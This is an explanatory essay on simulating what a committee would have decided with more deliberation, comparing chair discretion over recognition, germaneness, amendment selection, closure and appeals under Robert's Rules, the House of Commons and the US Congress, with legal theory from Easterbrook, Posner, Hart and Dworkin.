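# Chair discretion and gaps in written rules when a committee's deliberation is simulated

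## Simulating a committee's longer deliberation, and why its procedures are held fixed

Committees, boards and legislatures record their decisions in words, and eventually someone has to apply those words to a case that the members never discussed. One way to settle such a case is to simulate what would have happened if the body had kept deliberating. This means working out, on paper or with a computer program, which motions members would have made, who would have spoken and how the votes would have gone. The simulation needs a procedure, and the obvious choice is the body's own, which gives one set of rules and, ideally, one result. But that procedure includes a chair, who presides over the meeting and makes choices that the rules leave open.

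Suppose the grants committee of a charitable foundation tells its staff to renew three rural clinics' funding for another year at the current level. A week later, a city hospital takes over one of the clinics. The instruction doesn't cover takeovers, the payment is due on Friday, and the committee doesn't meet again for two months. The grants officer thinks the committee might have chosen to pay in full, pay half, or send the question to the finance subcommittee. She has her own view but distrusts it, because the money is not hers to direct. So she asks what the committee's seven members would have decided with another hour to deliberate.

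She could telephone all seven members and ask how each would vote. She would learn their individual positions, but not how a meeting might change the proposal through amendments, objections, and bargains in which one member gives way on one item to win support on the next.

### Imaginative reconstruction

Judges face the officer's problem whenever a statute has a gap. American lawyers call her method imaginative reconstruction. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, defines it in *Judges as Honest Agents* (2010) as asking what the enacting legislature would have done about a topic had it thought about it, and he thinks judges should not do this. The method's best-known forerunner is Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in a 1914 opinion on employers' liability that courts should read such statutes "with some imagination of the purposes which lie behind them". Richard Posner quotes the line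 in *Economics, Politics, and the Reading of Statutes and the Constitution* (1982) as an example of realism on the bench. Posner, who later served with Easterbrook on the same court, became the method's leading modern advocate. He told judges to put themselves in the position of the legislators who passed the statute and work out how those legislators would have wanted it applied.

Posner compared an unclear statute to a garbled order, as when a platoon leader hears "Go" and then static, or a secretary is told to cancel lunch with one person when the calendar shows lunch with another. Each has to act, and neither should take the order literally. Easterbrook, in *What Does Legislative History Tell Us?* (1990), agrees about platoon leaders and secretaries but objects that the examples assume one living principal with one aim. He objects to the analogy with contracts for the same reason. Courts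 fill gaps in contracts by asking what the parties would have agreed, and he argues that this works because both parties mostly want to make money, which gives the court a standard for writing the missing term. Legislators have no such common objective, so a judge who fills the gap favours some members of the winning coalition over others, or perhaps even favours the losers.

Posner's own article shows how much the reconstructed answer depends on what one assumes about the legislators. A statute may set public penalties for violations but have no provision on whether injured people may sue. If the penalties are too weak to work, a judge who believes the legislature was pursuing the public interest will be inclined to allow private suits to make the statute effective. A judge who believes an interest group procured the statute will conclude that the group lacked the votes for an effective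 law and that the court should not give it what it failed to win. Posner conceded that judges lack the means to tell which kind of statute they are reading, and he predicted that their decisions would look inconsistent.

The objection that matters most for simulated committees is that even a court that knew every legislator's preferences could not tell what the legislature would have done with a proposal it never considered. Easterbrook made this argument in "Statutes' Domains" (1983), which *Statutes’ Domains and Judges’ Prerogatives*, a later essay on his work, treats as a foundation of both textualism and the use of public choice theory (the economics of voting and politics) in reading statutes. Legislatures take proposals one at a time, so the order can decide which one survives, and someone who controls the order can bring a body to adopt proposals that only a minority supports. By 1990,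 Easterbrook was calling even the shrewdest inductions about what Congress would have done "just paths not taken".

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made the same point in the title of a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It': Legislative Intent as Oxymoron". A legislature's members have different aims, and majority voting does not reliably combine those aims into one ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shepsle concluded that the phrase "legislative intent" contradicts itself.

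Easterbrook adds that judges are bad at the exercise in practice. His main example is *Logan v. United States*, which his own court decided in 2006. A federal statute lengthened sentences for people with earlier serious convictions, but disregarded a conviction if the state had since restored the person's civil rights. Wisconsin takes civil rights away from felons but not from people convicted of misdemeanours, some of which count as serious under the federal definition. People convicted of those misdemeanours had no lost rights for the state to restore, so the lesser state crime could lead to the longer federal sentence. In an earlier case, another appeals court had asked how a sensible legislature would have handled this, and was confident that Congress would have treated rights never lost like rights restored. But Congress had addressed the same question in a neighbouring provision on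 domestic-violence misdemeanours, and had decided that rights never lost did not count as restored.

Easterbrook also cites Justice Brennan's 1977 prediction that Congress was sure to let indirect purchasers sue under the antitrust laws, which it still had not done thirty-three years later. Brennan was forecasting what a sitting Congress would do rather than reconstructing what a past one would have done, but Easterbrook reasonably asks why judges should do better with legislators who died fifty years ago. A critic picked these cases, and they can't be used to estimate an error rate. *Logan* is still useful because reconstructions can so rarely be checked.

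Part of the problem, on his account, is that legislatures pass packages. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overturned several Supreme Court decisions that had favoured employers, as dissenting justices had expected. But it also changed some decisions that had favoured workers and capped damages, and it would not have passed without those provisions. A judge who had considered one decision in isolation would have misjudged the politics. The grants officer has the same worry on a smaller scale. Two members might have allowed the clinic payment in exchange for a larger grant to a school, but a simulation limited to the clinic question cannot include that trade.

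Easterbrook would advise her to stop simulating. He thinks an enactment covers what its makers agreed on, and a judge facing a question beyond that agreement should look for another rule. His example is a rule of evidence that protected "the defendant" against the use of old convictions. The debates behind it concerned only criminal defendants, so he would confine the rule to criminal trials and decide civil ones under a general rule about unfair prejudice. The foundation may have a general policy on grants to organisations that change hands. If it does, she should probably read that before simulating the committee. Simulation is for cases where no such fallback exists, or where the fallback is to do what the committee would have wanted.

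Defenders of legislative intent reply that only a few members need to have had the intention. Solan (2005), in *Private Language, Public Laws*, draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to argue that people routinely attribute an intention to a group based on what a few members intended, provided the group agreed beforehand on the part those few would play. A legislature that leaves the details of a bill to a small group of members and then passes it fits this description well. A single legislator's incidental remarks do not, because nobody delegated anything to the speaker. This argument answers Shepsle well when the few had a view, but it doesn't help the grants officer if nobody on the committee had thought about takeovers.

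Solan is writing about drafters, but his argument has a consequence for the chair. Members who adopt rules that provide for a chair have agreed in advance that one person's judgement will settle certain matters for everybody. If delegation can make the drafters' intention the legislature's, it can also make the chair's ruling (the chair's decision on how a rule applies to the case at hand) the committee's act. If so, the officer has to know how the chair would have ruled and cannot filter the chair out of the simulation as noise.

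### Holding the procedures fixed

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have considered hypothetical deliberation on a far larger scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposed that a very capable AI should act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, so far as those wishes would agree. In 2012 Paul Christiano proposed "indirect normativity", which defines an AI's goal as whatever a person would write down after deliberating in an idealised setting with enormous amounts of time and computing power. Both proposals require someone to choose a process of reflection, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines that choice in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). A person could reflect for a year or a century, alone or with others, and could read the same books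 in a different order. Different processes may leave the same person with different values, and Carlsmith doubts that anything about the person as they are now determines which process is right.

A committee looks better off here than a person, who has adopted no standing rules for thinking about their own life. The committee adopted rules for its meetings before the clinic question came up.

How much this could help depends on how path-dependent the process is, meaning how much its result depends on the order of steps and not only on what the members want. Suppose four of the seven members would vote for a proposal to pay the clinic in full, and five would vote for a proposal to send the question to the finance subcommittee. At least two members would vote for both. If the committee votes on payment first, the clinic has its money on Friday and the referral never comes up. If it votes on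 referral first, the clinic waits, even though every member's opinion is the same. Members who see the next vote coming can adjust, but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that the order still influences them once one counts all the kinds of agenda that ordinary parliamentary practice allows.

An officer who can choose the order of the votes can therefore determine the outcome, perhaps without noticing. Under the committee's rules, she can't choose the order. Many rulebooks cover this particular case by letting a member move a referral while a motion to pay is pending and requiring a vote on the referral first.

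This hope has respectable theoretical support, some of it from Shepsle. In his account of Congress, under majority voting alone, some other majority can defeat any outcome, and procedures end the cycle. Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, builds on that work to defend the use of legislative records. She points out that lawyers do not dismiss a Supreme Court judgment because nine justices have no single intent. They find out who won and read the majority opinion. She wants them to read Congress by its own rules in the same way, starting from the last relevant decision on the text and never citing the losing side's speeches as authority for what the text means. She argues that this approach makes several famously muddled cases manageable.

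Nourse uses the rules to interpret decisions that Congress made. The officer has no last relevant decision to start from. Her simulation has to generate the votes as well as interpret them, so she must also use the rules to move the meeting from each step to the next. Nourse considers only the standing rules of the House and the Senate, and excludes the special rules made for debating a particular bill. Those special rules would matter a great deal in simulating Congress, because in the House they commonly determine which amendments members may offer. A simulation of a debate that never took place would have to invent the special rules for it.

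### The person in the chair

In the clinic example, the rules put a referral to the vote before the motion to pay, but only if a member moves the referral. To do that, the member needs recognition, which is the chair's act of giving someone the right to speak or make a motion. Two members raise their hands, one to move the referral and the other to move to end the debate and vote on paying at once. In most committees the chair simply picks one of them, and here that choice may decide whether the clinic gets its money.

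The written rules (all the procedural texts the body has adopted) don't determine which of the two raised hands the chair should recognize. This is a delegated choice, meaning that the rules give it to the chair without stating how to make it. Reading the rules more carefully therefore cannot settle it.

A vague standard, by contrast, binds the chair but has unclear cases. Rules often require an amendment to be germane, or relevant to the question under discussion. If the committee is debating a payment to the clinic, an amendment about the size of the payment is clearly germane, and one about repainting the committee room clearly isn't. An amendment to pay only if the hospital keeps the maternity ward open is arguable, and two conscientious chairs could rule on it in opposite ways.

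A longer rulebook would not necessarily remove the disagreement either. Easterbrook, in *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation* (2017), discusses a book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner that lists fifty-seven approved canons, or working rules, for reading statutes. He finds no algorithm in it, because every canon is tacitly qualified by "unless the context indicates otherwise". In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), all eight participating justices accepted the canon that a qualifying phrase at the end of a list of unlike items attaches only to the nearest item, but they disagreed about whether the items in the case were alike. Easterbrook, who has spent decades arguing for close attention to text, did not think that either side could be called wrong. Since the justices disagreed despite full briefing and months to think, a chair with thirty seconds is unlikely to find that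 the word "germane" settles the matter.

The third kind of gap is silence, where the written rules don't cover a matter at all. For example, a member attending by telephone might be cut off while the secretary is calling the roll. Rules written before anyone joined by telephone may have no provision for waiting, calling the roll again or counting the member as absent. The committee may have a custom for this. If it doesn't, the chair improvises, and the other members accept the decision or object.

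Whether a simulated committee can give the officer a settled answer despite these gaps depends on what "settled" means. People easily confuse three properties that a simulation may or may not have.

An answer is determinate when the facts and the rules together settle it. Suppose the vote on paying splits three to three, with the chair not voting, and under the rules a tied motion fails. Then the motion fails, and the officer does not need to know the chair's opinions. If the rules instead allowed the chair to break a tie, the rules and the six votes would no longer settle the result. The officer would also need to know how this chair would have voted, if there is a fact about that.

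A procedure is deterministic when the same input always gives the same output. This is much easier to achieve. A programmer who uses a random number generator to choose between the two raised hands can make the program deterministic by fixing the seed, the number the generator starts from. The simulated chair will then recognise the same member in every run. With a different seed, the chair might have recognised the other member, and nothing about the committee gives a reason to prefer either seed.

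A procedure is stable when changes that ought not to matter leave the output unchanged. The officer runs her simulated committee with two background memos, then runs it again with the memos in the opposite order. If the committee funds the clinic in one run and makes it wait in the other, the simulation is unstable, even if each order gives the same result every time.

Stability is worth testing for, and a failure is bad news, but passing is weaker evidence than she might hope. Suppose a simulated chair recognises members in alphabetical order. The result is the same on every run, even with the memos swapped. Abbott speaks first and moves to end the debate, the others agree, and Young never gets to propose the referral. The clinic is paid every time because the chair calls on members alphabetically.

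## What written rules leave to the chair

The wording of the committee's rules determines how much the grants officer needs to know about the chair. Suppose the foundation has adopted *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that the US Army engineer Henry Martyn Robert first published in 1876 and that many American charities, churches and clubs still use. The current edition is the 12th, from 2020. People cite it by section and paragraph, so 42:9 means the ninth paragraph of section 42. Its rules are defaults that give way to the law and to a body's own bylaws and special rules, as Robert's Rules Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

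Robert did not think he had covered everything. In *Robert's Rules of Order*, he conceded that "there must necessarily be a large number of doubtful cases" about when the practice of Congress binds other assemblies. His successors have been filling gaps since. The Robert's Rules Association's *What's New in the 12th Edition of Robert's Rules of Order* (2020) lists 89 changes from the 2011 edition. One of them, at 4:22, clarifies the chair's discretion to let members consult briefly before a motion is formally before the meeting.

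The British House of Commons, the US House of Representatives and the US Senate are useful comparisons, because their rules are much tighter than Robert's in some places and much looser in others.

### Who speaks next

Under Robert's Rules, the chair must recognize anyone who seeks the floor when entitled to it, according to *Rights of Members* (2024), a summary of the 12th edition by the advocacy group OK Grassroots. Jim Slaughter's *Handling of a Motion*, a short guide by a professional parliamentarian, gives the order of priority when two people seek the floor at the same time. The member who made the motion comes first, then members who have not yet spoken on it, and after that the chair alternates between supporters and opponents "if possible". A handbook excerpted on BookLife traces the mover's priority to 42:9 and treats the priority for members who have not yet spoken as binding too.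 If two people rank equally, the floor goes to whoever rose first.

That looks like enough to settle most cases, but not the clinic case. Suppose a member named Mills has moved to pay the clinic in full and has spoken for her motion. Abbott and Young again raise their hands together, Abbott to end the debate and Young to move the referral. Neither has spoken. Mills spoke in favour, so the next speaker should be an opponent. It's unclear whether Young is one, because she may be happy to pay once the subcommittee has looked at the takeover, and the chair may not know what she wants until she has the floor. If the chair counts her as an opponent, she goes first. If he doesn't, the ranking doesn't decide between them and he picks. So this part of the rules contains a vague standard (which side a member is on) followed by a delegated choice, and both come up in an ordinary meeting of seven people.

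A rule about who rose first causes a different problem. It may settle the matter in a real meeting, where somebody did rise first, but a simulated meeting has no such fact until the program supplies one. The US Senate's Rule XIX requires the presiding officer to recognize the senator who first addresses the chair, which on paper leaves him no choice. Someone simulating a Senate debate would have to decide which senator spoke up first, perhaps at random, and that decision would determine who speaks, as the chair's discretion does under other rules. The US House's Rule XVII explicitly delegates the choice to the Speaker, who names the member to speak first when two or more rise at once.

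The Commons has no standing order, as its main written rules are called, that ranks speakers. (Under Robert's Rules, a "standing rule" is a lesser kind of rule that a majority can usually adopt without notice.) By custom, members who want to speak try to catch the Speaker's eye, and the Speaker chooses whom to call. This custom is so well established that members would not think of the missing rule as a gap. A simulator working only from the standing orders would find nothing about who speaks next.

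Robert's Rules relaxes procedure further for small boards, meaning those with no more than about a dozen members present, and committees follow much the same pattern. Jim Slaughter lists the differences from 49:21: members may raise a hand instead of standing, motions need no second, members may speak any number of times except on an appeal, and the chair can speak and vote. The Robert's Rules Association notes that the chair of a small board or committee can also make motions, like any other member. In a large assembly, the chair must refrain from making motions or joining the debate, and votes only by ballot or when his vote would change the result.

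The chair of the grants committee might propose the referral himself without waiting for Young, so the officer needs to know the chair's views on the clinic as well as how he runs meetings. These could be hard to separate in practice, because a chair who favours referral and recognizes Young may be acting on his idea of fairness or his idea of good grant-making.

Having no limit on speeches also affects the officer's hypothetical extra hour. *Robert's Rules (10th edition)* (Wilson, 2008), a summary for a college faculty, says that larger assemblies usually limit each member to two ten-minute speeches on a question, with no queue of speakers. Even under those limits, seven members could speak for 140 minutes on a single motion. If the members are talkative, an hour would be too short for all of them, and the chair would determine whose arguments go unheard by choosing whom to recognize.

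### What counts as relevant

The requirement that an amendment be germane is the clearest example of a vague standard in the rulebooks. Robert's Rules (12:6) requires an amendment to be closely related to the subject of the motion or to have a bearing on it. The US House applies a stricter test. Its Rule XVI bars amendments on a "subject different" from the one under consideration, and *House Practice*, the chamber's procedural manual, states that two related subjects are not necessarily germane to each other.

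The House has tried harder than most bodies to turn this standard into something a chair can apply. Under a list called *The Tests of Germaneness*, the chair considers whether the amendment relates to the bill's subject matter, whether its fundamental purpose fits the bill's, and whether it falls within the jurisdiction of the committee that handled the bill. Further tests concern scope, and under these a member can amend a general subject with a specific proposal but not the other way round. *Germaneness* (2009) gives the example that an amendment can narrow a provision on fruit to apples but can't widen one on apples to fruit. The precedents apply this rule quite literally. According to a later edition of *House Practice*, the chair ruled out an amendment changing "livestock" to "agricultural" in a bill on emergency loans to livestock producers because it broadened the class of borrowers.

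Some of these tests would help the officer. If the motion is to pay one clinic, an amendment to pay every rural clinic fails the scope test, and two chairs would probably agree on that. The amendment from the earlier example, to pay only if the hospital keeps the maternity ward open, is harder because the test requires the chair to compare purposes without specifying how broadly to describe them. If he describes the motion's purpose as honouring a grant, he will probably find that the maternity ward is a different subject, but if he describes it as keeping health care available in a rural district, the ward is central to it.

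Adding tests may even widen the chair's options. None of the tests outranks the others, and *Germaneness* gives the rule of thumb that an amendment failing any one of them is not germane. A chair who wants to keep an amendment out can therefore look to any of the tests for a reason.

One House precedent reduces the information a simulation needs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler-Brown Precedents* records that the chair judges germaneness on the amendment's text and does not speculate about laws or administrative actions that might follow from it. The precedent comes from a 1977 ruling that admitted an amendment to recover food stamp benefits from people above certain incomes. Under that approach, the grants committee's chair wouldn't need to predict what the hospital would do with its maternity ward, but he would still have to decide whether the condition belongs with the payment.

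In a hard case, Robert's Rules also let the chair announce that he is in doubt and hand the question to the members. *Appeals* (Wilson, 2010) quotes the formula from the 10th edition. The officer then has to simulate six or seven votes, which was necessary anyway, instead of the chair's own decision. But a chair will do this only when he is in doubt, so some chairs will rarely do it.

The US Senate uses the same device more systematically. It has no general requirement that amendments be germane, but one applies when senators have voted to limit debate (a procedure called cloture), when they have agreed to it by unanimous consent, or when a statute imposes it for a particular kind of bill. In those cases, the presiding officer rules on germaneness (U.S. Senate, 1992). For amendments to spending bills under Rule XVI, the senators vote on it instead. The presiding officer may also pass a question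 to them if no rule or precedent covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, reports one recent instance of this in December 2018 and two on a single day in May 2025.

In both chambers of Congress, the chair normally enforces rules, including germaneness rules, only when a member objects. In the House, a member generally has to object to an amendment before its sponsor starts explaining it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the House of Representatives* (2025). So a simulation that applies the rules automatically would block amendments that real members would have let through, either out of courtesy or because they noticed the problem too late.

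The Commons also has a relevance rule for speeches. Under Standing Order No. 42, the chair can stop a member who persists in irrelevance or tedious repetition. "Tedious" is a very vague standard, so the chair has to judge how much repetition is too much.

### Which proposals reach a vote

Robert's Rules clearly specify the order of votes. The main motion and the motions to change it, delay it or close debate on it each have a rank, and members vote on the highest-ranking pending motion first. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Parliamentary Motions Guide* (2022) prints the ranking from the 11th edition, and the 12th keeps it. A referral ranks above an amendment, which ranks above the main motion, and a motion to close debate ranks above all three. Incidental motions, such as appeals, are not part of this ranking, and the meeting deals with each as it arises. Once Mills's motion and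 Young's referral are both before the committee, a chair who follows the rules cannot choose which one members vote on first.

The chair does not control the agenda. The president of a society often drafts one, but under Robert's Rules (41:62) it binds nobody until the members adopt it, and any member can move to change it before then. After adoption, taking an item out of turn can require a two-thirds vote to suspend the rules, according to Churchwide Assembly's *Synopsis of Robert's Rules of Order Newly Revised* (2022).

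If an amendment seems uncontroversial, the chair may ask whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declare it adopted by unanimous consent (12:91). A single objection sends the amendment to debate and a vote, but the chair chooses when to ask. That choice can affect the result, because a member who would have voted no may not want to be the one person who holds up the meeting. A simulation that counts only how each member would vote would miss this effect.

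The Commons gives its chair much more power over what members vote on. Under Standing Order No. 32, "the Speaker shall have power to select the amendments" to be proposed to a motion or bill, and members never vote on amendments left out. The current text, in UK Parliament's *Selection of amendments*, lets the Speaker ask a member to explain the object of an amendment so that the Speaker can "form a judgement upon it", but it contains no criteria for that judgement or for choosing among amendments. The order doesn't require the Speaker to explain the result, and by settled practice Speakers don't.

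The order has grown since the House adopted it in February 1919. UK Parliament's archive of earlier versions shows that a single sentence originally covered new clauses and amendments to motions and bills. In 1963 the House added certain procedural motions, including motions to send a bill back to committee. In 1971 it added new schedules and changes made by the House of Lords, and by 1994 the power also covered motions about how the House would handle a bill. Each change extended what the Speaker could select from or settled which of the Speaker's deputies could select, but none added a criterion for selection. The sentence about forming a judgement is still there after more than a century.

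The Commons added detail to this order over decades, but the 2022 version is no more useful to a simulator than the 1919 version for predicting which amendments the Speaker would select.

Statements outside the order do give some idea of what the power is for. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1978), the official report of Parliament, a member quotes *Erskine May*, the standard treatise on procedure, which describes selection as a check on repeating debates that a committee has already had. With statements like this, the chair has something closer to a vague standard than a choice with no criteria. They help most with amendments that only repeat an old argument.

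In 1948 Colonel Ropner, who sometimes served as a temporary chairman, pointed out another gap in the order. It gave certain named officers the power of selection but no power to delegate it. Yet stand-ins regularly carried out selections that the Speaker or the Chairman of Ways and Means had made beforehand, a practice Ropner called a skeleton in the cupboard. The Speaker replied, according to Hansard, that the order did not lay down the practice but did permit it: "It does not say 'no.'" He added that it would be unworkable for him to return to the chair whenever the House reached an amendment he meant to pass over. One could equally argue that a power given to named officers belongs to them alone. The text did not settle the question, and the Speaker relied on long practice and convenience.

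### When debate ends

Robert's Rules give the chair little discretion over when debate ends. He can't close debate because he has heard enough, or rush it so that members lose their chance to speak or make motions. Shouting "Question!" doesn't close it either. Unless everyone consents to end debate, 16:6–7 requires a member to obtain recognition, move to close debate, find a seconder and win a two-thirds vote. The 12th edition treats it as a fundamental principle that only a two-thirds vote can suppress a main question without free debate (17:15).

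The default rules bar motions to close debate in committees but allow them in small boards. If the foundation calls its seven grant-makers a committee, Abbott cannot move to close debate, whoever is in the chair, unless a special rule allows it. Suppose the foundation has such a rule. With all seven voting, Abbott needs five votes. If he gets them, the committee votes on payment and Young can no longer propose her referral. If he falls short, debate continues and she can try again for the floor. The chair's choice between the two raised hands can still keep Young from proposing her referral, but only if four other members vote with Abbott.

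Other motions can also block a referral. *Official Interpretations*, from the Robert's Rules Association, addresses one case. Under the 10th edition of Robert's Rules, once members had set a time for debate to close, nobody could move to refer the question or postpone it to a later date. Another passage in that edition seemed to allow it, so a chair consulting the book during a meeting could have read it either way. *Official Interpretations* resolves the conflict by applying the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one. The 12th edition revised the section to make the effects of the different forms of the motion clearer.

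Standing Order No. 36 allows a member of the Commons to move that the House vote at once. House of Commons' *Standing Orders* (2019) dates the order to 1887. The Speaker must put that motion to the House unless it appears to be an abuse of the rules or an infringement of the rights of the minority. The minority is not entitled to a fixed amount of debate, so the Speaker has to judge whether it has had enough.

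Every deliberative body also needs some protection against members who make motions only to waste time. Rulebooks call such motions dilatory, and to identify one the chair usually has to decide why the member made it. Robert's Rules place some limits on this judgment. The chair should give the maker of a motion the benefit of the doubt, may not habitually refuse motions merely to speed things up, and must give a valid reason for ruling a motion out of order.

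A duty to give reasons makes a ruling easier to simulate, because a program can at least check whether the chair's stated ground is valid under the rules. But it doesn't settle the ruling when there are valid grounds on both sides. If Young moved her referral again an hour after losing it, one chair could reject the motion as dilatory and another could allow it because the debate had moved on, and both would have met the duty.

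### Who can send a question elsewhere

Under Robert's Rules, the members decide whether to refer a question to a committee. A motion to refer needs a second in a larger assembly, is open to debate and amendment, and passes by majority vote. The chair can't send the clinic question to the finance subcommittee on his own authority or block the referral once a majority has voted for it. He can influence the decision by choosing whom to recognize and, in a small body, by making a motion and voting himself.

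The Commons rule is nearly the reverse for motions to send a bill to a committee. Standing Order No. 32 treats these motions as amendments, so the Speaker can choose whether to select them. Until 1980, the order covered only motions to send a bill back to a committee. The House then extended it to first referrals. Norman St John-Stevas, the minister who proposed the change, told the House, according to Hansard, that it would allow the Speaker to select such motions "or, if he does not wish to, not to select" them. The House agreed to the change without a vote.

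If the grants committee had that rule, the answer to the officer's question could depend entirely on the chair. Even if Young had the floor and five votes for her referral, the chair could decline to put it to the committee without explaining why.

### How an appeal works

Members can often overturn a ruling they dislike by appealing it, which puts the ruling to a vote. If appeals were always available, a simulation could in principle replace the chair's judgement with the members' votes wherever the two might differ.

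Suppose the chair rules that the maternity-ward amendment is not germane. Under Robert's Rules, the member who proposed it must appeal before the meeting moves on to contest the ruling, and may interrupt a speaker to do so. In most assemblies, another member must second the appeal. The members can then debate it, unless the ruling concerned improper language, the rules for speaking or the order of business, or was made while an undebatable motion was immediately pending. The chair may speak first and last, and every other member may speak once. The chair then asks the members to vote on whether to sustain the ruling.

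When a chair's ruling is appealed, a tie vote sustains it. A program can easily get this wrong, because the question is whether to sustain the ruling and a tie normally defeats a motion. Wilson notes that the chair may vote to create the tie. On the seven-member committee, the ruling stands if the other six members split three to three. If one of them abstains and the rest vote three to two against the chair, he can sustain the ruling by voting for it himself. When all six vote, his opponents need four votes to overturn it.

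When a member asks the chair what the rules allow, the reply is an opinion rather than a ruling, so nobody can appeal it. To challenge it, the member has to act against the opinion, receive an adverse ruling and appeal that ruling. The 12th edition discusses this manoeuvre at 33:5 and adds that being able to use it doesn't give the member a right to the action itself. A simulated member who accepts the chair's first answer would miss a vote that a more experienced member would have obtained.

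Members also cannot appeal a ruling on a point "about which there cannot possibly be two reasonable opinions", a phrase from Robert's Rules quoted in Civility's *How to Appeal a Ruling by the Chair*. This makes sense for a simulation, because members need a vote to choose an answer only when the rules allow more than one. The chair still has to decide whether a point admits two reasonable opinions, and members could disagree about that.

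Members who lose patience with the chair can temporarily replace him. The Robert's Rules Association, interpreting the 10th edition, held that a two-thirds vote can suspend the rules and put someone else in the chair for all or part of a session, even if the bylaws say that the president presides at every meeting. A simulation that keeps the same chair throughout excludes this possibility.

The US House has a similar procedure. Any one member can appeal a ruling by the chair, and the members decide by majority vote. They can debate the appeal, but a majority can end the debate early, and in the full House a majority can also defeat the appeal by voting to table it. The U.S. House of Representatives manual describes the right of appeal as insurance "against the arbitrary control of the Speaker". However, members cannot appeal the Speaker's decision about whom to recognize, or a ruling that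 a motion is dilatory. An appeal can itself be out of order as dilatory, according to an older edition of *House Practice*.

These exclusions cover the powers where the chair has the most latitude. A House member can appeal a germaneness ruling, which rests on published tests and volumes of precedent, but not the Speaker's choice of who gets to offer a motion. This makes sense, because a body that voted on every act of recognition would have little time for its business. But a simulation that adopted the House's appeal would still leave the chair's most discretionary decisions without an appeal.

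Senators can't appeal the chair's decisions about whom to recognize. They can appeal most other rulings, and a simple majority usually decides, although overturning a ruling on most budget points takes three-fifths of the whole Senate. Senators can usually debate an appeal at length, and ending that debate may also require three-fifths. So a majority that thinks the chair is wrong may still be unable to bring the appeal to a vote.

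Rulings in both chambers also become precedents for later chairs. In the Senate, a decision by vote of the senators carries the most weight, a ruling made without a vote carries somewhat less, and an answer to a member's inquiry carries less still. If a simulated meeting includes two rulings on the same point, the second should take account of the first, so an early guess by the program can affect the rest of the meeting.

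Members of the House of Commons cannot appeal the Speaker's decisions. A member who objects has to submit a separate motion about the Speaker's conduct, and even if that motion passed, it would not by itself bring an amendment the Speaker had not selected to a vote.

### The chair's powers compared

In the table, "members decide" means that the rules leave the decision to a vote, so the chair affects it mainly by choosing whom to recognize.

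| Power | Body | Sort of gap | Appeal available? | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Robert's Rules | Vague standard on alternating sides, then delegated choice | Yes, after a point of order | No |
| Recognition | House of Commons | Silence, filled by custom | No | No |
| Recognition | US House | Delegated choice | No | No |
| Recognition | US Senate | Little on paper, but a simulation must invent who spoke first | No | No |
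| Germaneness of amendments | Robert's Rules | Vague standard | Yes | Yes, to rule an amendment out |
| Germaneness of amendments | US House | Vague standard with detailed tests | Yes | No, though the Speaker often gives them |
| Germaneness of amendments | US Senate | Vague standard, where the requirement applies | Yes; senators usually decide directly on spending bills | No general duty |
| Relevance of speeches | House of Commons | Vague standard | No | No |
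| Order of votes | Robert's Rules | Little, once the motions are pending | Yes, if the chair departs from the ranking | No |
| Selection of amendments | House of Commons | Delegated choice | No | No |
| Refusing dilatory motions | Robert's Rules | Vague standard | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing dilatory motions | US House | Vague standard | No | No |
| Closing debate | Robert's Rules | Members decide, by two-thirds | Only on the chair's rulings along the way | Not applicable |
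| Closing debate | House of Commons | Vague standard on abuse and minority rights, then members decide | No | No |
| Referral | Robert's Rules | Members decide, by majority | Only on the chair's rulings along the way | Not applicable |
| Referral of bills, by motion | House of Commons | Delegated choice whether members may vote on it | No | No |

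## Whether there is a fact about how the chair would have ruled

The grants officer can now list the choices that her committee's rules leave to the chair. She doesn't yet know whether they ruin her simulation. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Holding a committee's procedures fixed settles what it would have decided only if those procedures leave a single path from the start of the debate to the decision.
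2. The procedures leave some choices along the way to the chair.
3. Nothing else settles how the chair would have made those choices.
4. So more than one path remains, and the procedures don't settle what the committee would have decided.

The rulebooks confirm premise 2 for Robert's Rules, the Commons and both chambers of Congress. Premise 3 is much more doubtful, because its "nothing else" has to cover the purposes behind the rules, the committee's customs and the chair's character.

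### Where rules run out

The best-known account of gaps in rules comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, which shares only some of their features. Hart calls this open texture, and he argues that better drafting can't get rid of it. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The park's rule-makers preferred quiet to cars but never weighed quiet against children's toys, so whoever rules on the toy car has to weigh them for the first time.

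If Hart is right, the officer won't find the ruling on the maternity-ward amendment by studying the word "germane" more closely or by asking what the rule's drafters intended, because they never considered hospitals taking over clinics.

Hart also thought that sceptics greatly exaggerated this. Schauer (2008) explains that Hart accused the American legal realists, who doubted that rules do much to decide cases, of treating the unclear cases that people litigate as typical of law in general. Most of what a chair does is routine. Any competent chair would rule out an amendment about repainting the committee room, and the officer can predict that as safely as she can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally. According to Dajović's *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case that its words leave open, which leaves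 even fewer cases unclear. But the clinic's money may depend on a single decision, so it doesn't help the officer much that few of the chair's decisions are open.

### Dworkin's sergeant

Ronald Dworkin thought the word "discretion" was causing confusion. According to Nino's summary in *Dworkin and Legal Positivism*, Hart and other legal positivists saw that judges often can't apply a rule mechanically and have to use judgement. They concluded, wrongly in Dworkin's view, that judges in those cases have discretion in a much stronger sense.

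Dworkin's "The Model of Rules" (1967) gives the example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If his lieutenant tells him to take the five most experienced men, he may have to decide whether one year of combat counts for more than six years in barracks. That takes judgement, but the order still governs his choice and he can get it wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, the order doesn't settle which five he should take. The lieutenant could still call his choice stupid or malicious, but couldn't say he had picked the wrong five under the order.

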